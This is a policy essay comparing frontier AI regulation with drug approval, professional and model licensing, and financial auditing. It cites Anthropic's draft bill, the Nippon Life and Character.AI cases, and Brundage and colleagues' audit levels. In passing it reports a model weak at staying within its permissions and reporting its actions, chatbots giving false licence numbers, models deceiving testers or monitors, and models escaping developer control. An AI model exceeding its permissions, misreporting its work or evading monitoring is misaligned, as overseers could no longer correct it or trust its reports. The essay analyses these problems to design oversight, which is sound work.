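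Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the danger would also have to be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check the models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. But only that department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

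Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim judged Anthropic's draft better on company security and on AI that automates AI research, but said it made dangerous models much harder to block.

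Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed that nobody expects such a draft to contain everything its sponsor wants, but thought the terms unacceptable even as a compromise. Anthropic admitted that the part that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

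There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because the surprise export controls earlier in the year gave developers reason to fear that a president might use a veto to punish a company he disliked. But a court can guard against that without making the government prove the danger. A drug company has to prove to the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, and it can ask a court to review a refusal. A law on AI could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer and let a judge overturn a decision that had no basis in the evidence.

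The burden of proof matters more for AI than for drugs because the evidence is weaker. After a good trial, the FDA would reach the same decision about many drugs whichever side had the burden. Tests of a frontier model may leave its safety largely unsettled, in which case the side with the burden will usually lose. An agency that required evidence of safety as strong as a Phase III trial provides might never approve a model, or might quietly lower its standard until it approved them all. If the government instead had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model, it might never block any.

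GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difference. According to 凤凰网, Saachi Jain said that it was better at sustaining difficult tasks but weak at staying within its permissions and reporting what it had done. Suppose that OpenAI had wanted to release it anyway. Under a law like that of 1962, the company would have had to convince an agency that the benefits outweighed these faults, and its own findings would have made that difficult. Under voluntary testing, it could have released the model without convincing anyone. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that a model that tended to exceed its permissions was about to cause a disaster, probably using evidence that OpenAI had collected and understood better than the government did.

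## Licensing: who or what would hold the licence?

A professional licence gives the state power over the people who do a certain kind of work, whereas drug approval gives it power over a product. It isn't obvious who or what should hold a licence for AI. Some writers want to license the engineers who build it. Others would license a medical AI system much as states license doctors. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences for companies like their own.

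### How a professional licence works

Medical licensing has all the usual parts. A legislature reserves the practice of medicine for licence holders, so anyone else who diagnoses or treats patients breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. To get a licence in the United States, a doctor normally has to earn an accredited degree, pass a three-step national examination and treat patients under supervision as a resident. A licensed doctor has duties to patients, such as keeping their secrets and putting their interests first. Patients can sue for malpractice if care below the standard of a competent doctor harms them. A state board, usually with a majority of doctors, hears complaints and can order retraining, restrict what a doctor may do, or suspend or revoke the licence.

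Losing a licence is a serious punishment only if the work is illegal without one, so a licensing board's power depends on that ban. The ban also keeps out competitors, which lets licence holders charge more. A profession may therefore want licensing whether or not it protects the public.

Economists have found clearer effects of licensing on prices than on quality. In a 2015 review by the Obama administration, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed American workers and found that 29% needed a government licence for their job. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence, though some of that gap may reflect unmeasured differences in ability. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared places on either side of a state border, where one state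 licensed an occupation and the other didn't, and estimated that licensing cut the number of workers in the occupation by 17% to 27%.

Stricter rules don't always help, even in medicine. Kleiner and colleagues studied nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do part of a doctor's job. In states that gave them less independence, a routine check-up for a child cost 3% to 16% more, and the researchers found no improvement in infant mortality.

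Early laws licensing midwives had a better result. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so Mark Anderson and colleagues could compare death rates as the laws came in. They estimated that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training, while doctors already knew simple ways to prevent infection.

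That suggests licensing helps most when some practitioners lack knowledge that others in the field already have. Frontier AI doesn't fit that description well, because even the best engineers don't know how to prove that a model is safe, so an exam couldn't test for that knowledge. But many people building more ordinary AI products make mistakes that a good course would have taught them to avoid.

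### Sharma's Hippocratic oath for engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, begins *AI's Hippocratic Oath* with mistakes of this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. A review of 62 models that used chest scans found none fit for clinical use, and hospitals were already using some of the tools on patients. Sharma blames basic errors in the data and testing, and the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate hospitals.

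She wants Congress to create a federal licensing board for the engineers who build commercial AI. They would need an approved education and would have to follow technical and ethical standards that the profession wrote and updated. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal with the power to suspend or revoke a licence, and people harmed by careless engineering could sue for malpractice. The board would decide which jobs counted as AI engineering. In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman made a similar but broader proposal for Britain. They would regulate anyone who develops AI systems in the course of business, whatever their job title, as Britain regulates people in financial services.

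Sharma's most distinctive claim is that a licence would let engineers refuse their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean negligent care. Similarly, an engineer told to skip a safety check could answer that skipping it would be malpractice. Sharma calls this power to refuse a "trump card" on development decisions in her earlier essay *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023). The company would have its own reason to listen, since it would probably pay for the engineer's malpractice insurance.

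Suppose a licensed engineer had to approve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's executives wanted to go ahead. If the head of safety systems held the licence and refused, the company couldn't have someone unlicensed sign instead, but it could look for another licence holder with fewer doubts. The refusal would hold only if the profession agreed that releasing the model was malpractice, so that anyone else who signed would risk a malpractice finding. Engineers would quickly agree about a colleague who faked test results, but they would find it much harder to agree on how much deception by a model in testing is too much.

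Sharma would also let the profession settle larger questions. She writes that if AI engineers concluded that publishing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not make its employees do it. That decision would affect competition, research and national security, and engineers' technical training gives them no special authority to make it. Hadfield and Clark complain that nobody elected standards bodies, and the same complaint applies to the engineering profession.

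### One signature for the work of hundreds

Large teams build frontier models, and when something goes wrong each member can say the fault was in someone else's part. Sharma looks to structural engineering for an answer. In 1981 walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected the defence that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. It held the engineer who had sealed the final design responsible for every element of the structure. Missouri later revoked two engineers' licences. Sharma wants a professional body to adopt the same rule for AI, so that whoever gives final approval to a product is responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the red-teaming.

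The rule would give that person a strong reason to demand proper records and ask awkward questions before signing. It was fair at the Hyatt because a competent engineer could have calculated that the change roughly doubled the load on a critical connection. But the person signing off a frontier model has no way to calculate whether it will deceive its users. If a wrong guess would end their career, sensible people may refuse to sign anything, or signing may become a formality, with the company insuring against the risk.

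Individual responsibility fits smaller products better. An engineer who approves a program for reading chest scans can check whether the team tested it on patients from other hospitals, and a tribunal can later find out whether the engineer checked.

### Sharma's replies to her critics

Critics say that AI engineering is too young to have standards worth enforcing, and the law professor Bryan Choi doubts for this reason that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that the field should professionalise because it is young. By her account, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and licensing, longer courses and harder exams helped turn medicine into a respectable profession. She argues that a young profession can begin by forbidding its worst practices and add detail as its members learn.

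The history supports Sharma on training, but the malpractice part of her plan would protect engineers who follow a bad custom. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry has been careless, but courts usually judge professionals by the custom of their profession. Sharma presents this as protection for diligent engineers. However, if most developers released models after a few weeks of inadequate testing, an engineer who did the same would also have a good defence. A young field is more likely than an old one to have customs like that.

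To protect innovation, Sharma would exempt university research and open-source communities, because they don't sell a service to the public. She adds that customary care protects respectable minority opinions, and that engineers could keep their licences when they left to found a company. Turner and Goodman think licensing would increase public trust and so encourage more people to use AI. These are reasonable points, but Blair and Chung's results suggest that a licence would also shrink the supply of engineers. The open-source exemption is hard to defend for powerful models, because a free model that millions of people download can do as much harm as one a company sells.

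The objection Sharma takes most seriously is that licensing boards protect their own members. She concedes that some licences, such as those for hair braiding, are hard to justify, and that medical boards lack the money and staff to police doctors properly. Her board would have as many members from outside the profession as inside it. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would enforce the board's standards and could also sue the board for restricting competition. The FTC has already taken such action against North Carolina's dental board, which was run mostly by dentists and had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had no automatic immunity from competition law.

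### The licence that software engineers didn't want

The United States has already tried to license software engineers. Texas began in 1998, when its engineering board recognised software engineering as a separate discipline. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing the following year because it thought the step premature and doubted that licences would make software more reliable. Critics also objected that the general engineering exam tested subjects, such as thermodynamics, that most programmers never study.

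The national council that writes engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and in 2018 the council announced that it would drop the exam. The last sitting was in April 2019.

This tested a licence that was almost voluntary, since programmers could keep writing software for their employers without it. Neither engineers nor companies valued the credential enough to seek it. A compulsory licence would have attracted far more candidates, though the doubts about what the exam should cover would have remained.

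Sharma writes that "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical" uses licensing, but this is only partly true in America. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so many people who design cars and aircraft have no licence. Government agencies regulate the vehicles instead. Engineers at OpenAI or Google are in much the same position as those designers, so Sharma's plan would go well beyond how engineers in industry are normally treated.

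Legislators sometimes remove the exemption. In September 2018 a gas company's crew in Massachusetts replaced an old main without accounting for the pressure sensors still attached to it. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. No licensed engineer had approved the plans, and within months the state required such approval for gas work. That rule covers a dangerous task with known methods. A narrow rule of the same kind might suit AI that controls a power station or doses a patient, even if requiring a licence for every AI engineer would be unsuitable.

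### Licensing a model as if it were a doctor

In medicine, the proposed licence holder may be the software itself. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) points out that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. But a generative model can discuss almost any illness. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add software to it, so it is unclear whose device the FDA should assess.

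One proposal would treat a clinical AI model more like a new doctor or nurse practitioner. The model would first take the equivalent of national board exams, then complete a "residency" in selected health systems, supervised by clinicians. Its licence would set out what it could do, for which patients and how independently, and each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow. The developer would retest the model every year on updated tests, and a board could put it on probation, demand changes or withdraw its licence, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

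Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed plan in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI how it would work in a rural clinic that had lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to at least match the median recent candidate on all three steps of the medical licensing exam. It would then see a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. A licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone. The licence would expire after a year or two unless a new federal office renewed it. Bergman thinks AI that only assists doctors cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them.

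The exam is the weakest part of the analogy. An exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who can answer the questions usually have other abilities, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood. A high score is weaker evidence that a model has those other abilities. Sharma cites early studies in which AI did very well on medical exams but wrote poor notes from patients' records. Models have improved a great deal since, but a licensing board would still have to test each ability separately.

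The supervised period carries over much better, because it tests the model on the clinic's own patients. So does a limited scope of practice, which divides a general-purpose model's work into tasks that a regulator can examine. The FDA's approach lacks this division when nobody can list the product's uses in advance.

### Can a board discipline a model?

A board could stop a model that ran on its developer's servers. It could also have a fault corrected in every copy at once, whereas retraining one careless surgeon doesn't improve the others. But suspending a widely used model would be more disruptive than suspending a doctor, which leaves one practice to find a replacement. If a single model served 500 rural clinics, suspending it would leave them all short of care on the same day, so the board might tolerate faults that it would never accept in a person.

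Discipline also works through fear, since most doctors never face a board but know that they could. A model has no career to protect, and the threat of punishment may not affect it, a doubt raised in the McGill Law Journal article. The threat therefore has to reach the people who can change the model. A doctor's record also follows the doctor for life, while a developer could replace a suspended model with a new version that had no record. The public database of disciplined models that Bressman and colleagues want would be of little use unless it also listed the companies behind them.

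Their plan does move some responsibility to developers. A supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while a model had a restricted licence or did risky work, and the developer would become liable as the model gained independence. In the same journal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye's (2025) editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" but described liability as still a "thorny question". The three also weren't sure that anyone could build boards with enough AI expertise.

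The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft law on the website of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), avoids some of these problems by licensing a company to provide clinical AI. ALEC is a conservative group that writes model bills for American states. Under the draft, every fully autonomous service would need a licence. The company would start with a provisional one and appoint a licensed physician as medical director. The state could fine the company, restrict its work or revoke its licence, so the threat of discipline would fall on someone able to respond to it.

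The draft is plainly meant to prevent doctors from using licensing to keep AI out. Practising clinicians would hold four of the nine seats on the advisory board. A new rule that seriously limited what the companies could do would need a two-thirds vote and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. These requirements would also make it hard for the state to act early on a danger that it only suspected. An opinion piece summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* likewise puts the duties, including accuracy tests, record-keeping and liability for foreseeable harm, on the organisations that build and deploy AI for professional work.

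### Chatbots that practise without a licence

People already ask chatbots for advice that only a licensed person may sell. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases to test whether providing such advice through a chatbot breaks the law. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a dispute over disability benefits with the insurer Nippon Life. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. According to Nippon Life, she showed the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. She fired him and used the chatbot to write dozens of court filings, one of which cited a case that didn't exist. In March 2026 the insurer sued OpenAI for $10.3 million (Stanford Law School, *Designed to Cross*).

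OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with the help of a tool. Kalish points out that OpenAI also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no legal skill. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which made and trained the tool. The case was still pending in October 2026.

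The insurer relies on an Illinois law from the 1800s against individuals practising law without a licence. Kalish thinks a 1917 law forbidding corporations to provide legal services fits better, but the insurer didn't use it. Under the 1917 law, whether ChatGPT is a person would matter little, because a company can break that law.

Medical cases are similar. CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* that a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI in July 2026. He claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him, and he accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that the parents of a woman with epilepsy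 also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice caused the harm.

Pennsylvania has a simpler complaint, about a chatbot that claimed to hold a licence. A state investigator told "Emilie", a character on Character.AI, that he felt sad and empty. Emilie offered to assess whether medication might help, said that she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the medical board asks a court to stop the company. State law doesn't require the board to show that anyone was hurt. According to White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (2026), chatbots on five other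 websites also invented Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter tested them.

A ban on false credentials carries over easily to AI. It protects the value of real licences, and a company can obey it without making its chatbot useless. Reserving the whole field of advice to licensed people is harder to justify, because no state board will examine ChatGPT and license it as a lawyer. If a court found that ChatGPT was practising law, OpenAI would have little choice but to block its legal answers. Some users would be safer, but others would get no advice at all because they can't afford a lawyer. The research on nurse practitioners suggests that reserving a field can raise prices without making patients healthier.

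US states have begun to set their own rules. Seven, including Illinois and Colorado, ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*), while Utah lets AI prescribe some drugs. Companies may object that the US Constitution protects advice as speech. A federal appeals court recently rejected a free-speech challenge to New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a state licence to consult its residents by video, relying on a long tradition of regulating medical practice (Law360, *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*). The ruling helps the states, but it concerned human doctors, and a judge may see a chatbot that answers the general public's questions as more like a medical encyclopedia.

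### Licensing the company

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Under his proposal, the agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed the most advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it. By 2025 Altman had changed his position, and he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

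A company licence is closer to a bank's charter or a television station's licence than to a doctor's. As in the professions, only licence holders could do the work, and they could lose that right. But no individual engineer would have a licence to lose, so a company licence would leave out the personal duty that Sharma cares about most.

Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that the government originally expected broadcasters to provide fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. The industry gradually got those conditions weakened or removed, but kept the protection from competitors. He fears that AI licences would likewise become a "golden ticket" for the biggest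 companies.

Wheeler also thinks licences would be impractical, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The FCC struggles with pirate radio stations, one of which consisted of just a laptop and a cheap transmitter, and he expects people to run AI without a licence too. He would keep the new agency that Altman proposed but drop the licence. The agency would set standards for the effects of all AI, as the FCC does for any device that gives off radio signals, including toys.

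Wheeler's experience is good evidence that licence holders will lobby to weaken their obligations. The comparison with the FCC is less convincing on competition. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away. An AI agency could license every company that met its standards, as states do with drivers, and the effect on competition would then depend mainly on the cost of qualifying. Dropping the licence doesn't solve the problem of piracy either, because someone who secretly runs a modified open-weight model can ignore Wheeler's standards as easily as a licensing rule.

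In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor further argue that licensing would be hard to enforce. Criminals won't apply for a licence, so the government would have to watch data centres for unlicensed training. That might work while training is expensive, but the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019 it became 44 times cheaper to train an image-recognition system to the same standard. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. The government would have to watch more and more people, and would need other countries to do the same. They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most.

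They also think licensing could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of products depend on the same few licensed models, one security flaw affects them all. If a model rates a job applicant poorly, every company that uses the model may reject that applicant. Licensed companies would also gain still more influence over the politicians who regulate them.

The argument from falling costs is strongest against a licence meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular AI ability. It is weaker against one that applies only to companies at the frontier, because the newest models remain expensive and few companies can build them. Delaying the spread of an ability by a few years may also be worthwhile. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals could use the time to repair them. Whether the delay justifies the loss of competition depends on how dangerous the newest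 models are, and Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this than Hinton is.

A company licence could also cover things that a licence to release one model would not, such as how a developer guards its unreleased models and uses them internally. But an agency would find it very hard to revoke the licence of a company like OpenAI, because everyone who relied on its products would lose them at once. Medical boards have milder penalties, which may be the most useful thing to copy. A board can forbid a surgeon to operate but let them keep seeing patients. An AI agency could similarly let a developer keep selling its existing products but forbid it to train a larger model until it had fixed its security. To use that power well, the agency would need to know what was happening inside the company between releases, so it would have to send in examiners or trust someone else's examiners.

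## Financial auditing: can a paid outside examiner be independent and informed?

Companies that sell shares to the American public have outside accounting firms audit their books. Many researchers, and now the White House, want AI developers to have their safety claims checked in a similar way. An auditor is useful only if it learns enough to form a sound opinion and is independent enough to publish an unfavorable one. The company can interfere with both, because it controls the information and pays the fee.

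### Auditing a revenue figure

Suppose a software company reports revenue of $500 million and a profit before tax of $60 million. These figures are management's claims. An auditor would test the revenue figure roughly like this:

1. The auditor starts from a public accounting standard. A company may count a sale as revenue only when the customer gets what it paid for, so a three-year subscription paid in advance doesn't all belong to the first year.
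2. The auditor decides how big an error would matter to an investor, which accountants call materiality. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, or $3 million here. A smaller error can still be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit.
3. The auditor looks for the places where the figure could most easily be wrong, such as large contracts signed in the last week of the year.
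4. The auditor tests a sample of those sales against contracts and bank records, and writes to some customers to ask what they owe.
5. The auditor asks management to correct any errors, and then gives an opinion.

A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which means high but not complete confidence that the accounts contain no material error. Quarterly accounts usually get a lighter review, in which the auditor mostly asks questions and compares figures. This review gives only "limited assurance", meaning the auditor noticed nothing wrong.

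Much of the public thinks a clean audit opinion rules out fraud. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI auditors could face the same "expectations gap". The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43% of the frauds in its survey and external audits only 3%. Many of those frauds were thefts by employees, which can be too small to affect an audit opinion, and the survey couldn't count frauds that the prospect of an audit prevented. Still, an AI audit would probably be a poor substitute for protecting employees who report wrongdoing.

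### Auditing a safeguard

Now suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The auditor would lack most of what made the revenue figure checkable:

| | Revenue of $500 million | Safeguards against help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detailed public accounting rules | No agreed definition of "serious help", so mostly the developer's own policy |
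| Evidence | Contracts, bank records and replies from customers, much of it from outside the company | Tests run by the developer or the auditor, with hardly any outside record to compare them with |
| Materiality | A sum of money, such as $3 million | No agreed threshold, and a single reusable way past the safeguards might be enough |
| Period | A year that is over | Future use, including by people looking for weaknesses |

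Some claims about AI are much closer to a company's revenue figure, because an auditor can check them against records. The auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether the model on sale is the one it tested, and whether the right people approved the release. These checks would be valuable, but a developer could follow a bad procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Accounting has a milder version of this problem, because a company can keep accurate books while its business fails.

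Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against laws and good industry practice as well as the developers' own claims. If auditors checked only those claims, a company that claimed only to have thought about safety would pass. They acknowledge that nobody has yet written criteria that are detailed enough and widely accepted.

### Enron and Wirecard

Arthur Andersen knew a great deal about Enron. In February 2001 its senior partners met to decide whether to keep the company as a client. They discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and fees that might reach $100 million a year, and they kept the client. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm took him off Enron's work after Enron complained. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so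 the firm was also auditing arrangements it had helped to design.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, failed mainly in how it gathered evidence. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably didn't exist. For years, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money. An AI auditor who accepted a developer's own account of its tests would make a similar mistake.

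### Who audits the auditors?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and read the auditors' working papers, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so audit firms can't threaten its budget. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, although their independent directors now have to choose the firm.

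In 2024 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A serious deficiency means the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. The inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these rates suggest. The results are still poor for an old profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections, and AI auditors would start without such standards or a history of inspections.

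Inspection does seem to help. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite a study which found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors, mostly foreign, that it wasn't allowed to inspect.

Firms have also tried to cheat the inspectors. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff revised some of the working papers in advance. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned an auditor's questions beforehand could train its model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data in the tests to help detect whether a model has been trained on them.

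### Who paid for credit ratings

Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell bonds backed by mortgages could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one whose view was most favorable. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to about thirty mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83% of those securities.

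The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the crisis alone doesn't show how much harm the payment system did. An earlier change provides better evidence. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While Standard & Poor's charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's, and the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers.

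### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, who measured the pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and picked 233 at random for a new system:

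1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements at the same plants.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the technicians.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers took their own measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

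Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The plants' average pollution also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that the audited company shouldn't pay the auditor. That is a reasonable reading, but the researchers also changed who chose the auditors and how their work was checked, so the trial can't show how much payment alone mattered. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

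The Gujarat trial also had advantages that AI auditing lacks. Technicians could check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again with the same instrument. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's tests, which would expose careless or invented results, but both teams might be using a test that misses the danger. Random assignment is also harder in frontier AI, which has a handful of developers and few organisations able to examine them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. The plants also had a reason to cut pollution, because the regulator could punish them and even close them down.

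### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues set out what a full audit of a frontier developer might look like. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI, insure it or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the conclusion that the world needs more of it. But they are candid about how far current practice falls short. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, and their dates are from January 2026:

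| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model's answers and some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and anything the company hides | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's workings, safety records, and staff from several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
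| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and any decision or employee relevant to safety | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They describe level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible, and the dates they give for reaching both assume large investments soon. Level 4 borrows from arms control, because the United States and China might each one day want proof that the other was keeping an agreement about AI. At that level an auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat, whereas a level 1 auditor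 mostly takes the company's word.

The money would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Access and skilled staff are much scarcer.

The paper also argues that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor could correctly find that a chatbot is safe while the company uses a more dangerous model internally. Strong safeguards on a product are also little use if thieves can copy the model and run it without those safeguards. A financial auditor would be wary of a client that wanted an opinion on only its best subsidiary.

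Brundage and colleagues borrow much of their design for AI auditing from other industries. Software companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and the paper wants AI auditors to search for weaknesses in the same way instead of working through a checklist. It also takes a warning from aviation about letting a company certify itself. The American regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In an internal survey of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers.

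Financial rules on independence are harder to copy. Some treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor whose only income was equal fees from six clients would get about 17% from each. The auditor could take on other kinds of client, or regulators could raise the limit, but a higher limit would weaken the protection. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them.

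The paper warns of a serious risk of "rubber stamping" if developers go on choosing and paying their examiners. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Business customers could also pay, or a regulator could run a fund financed by a levy on the industry. The paper doesn't choose between these options, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. For level 3, it would already bar developers from paying their examiners. The trial in Gujarat is a good reason to try the regulator's fund first, ideally with the random checks as well.

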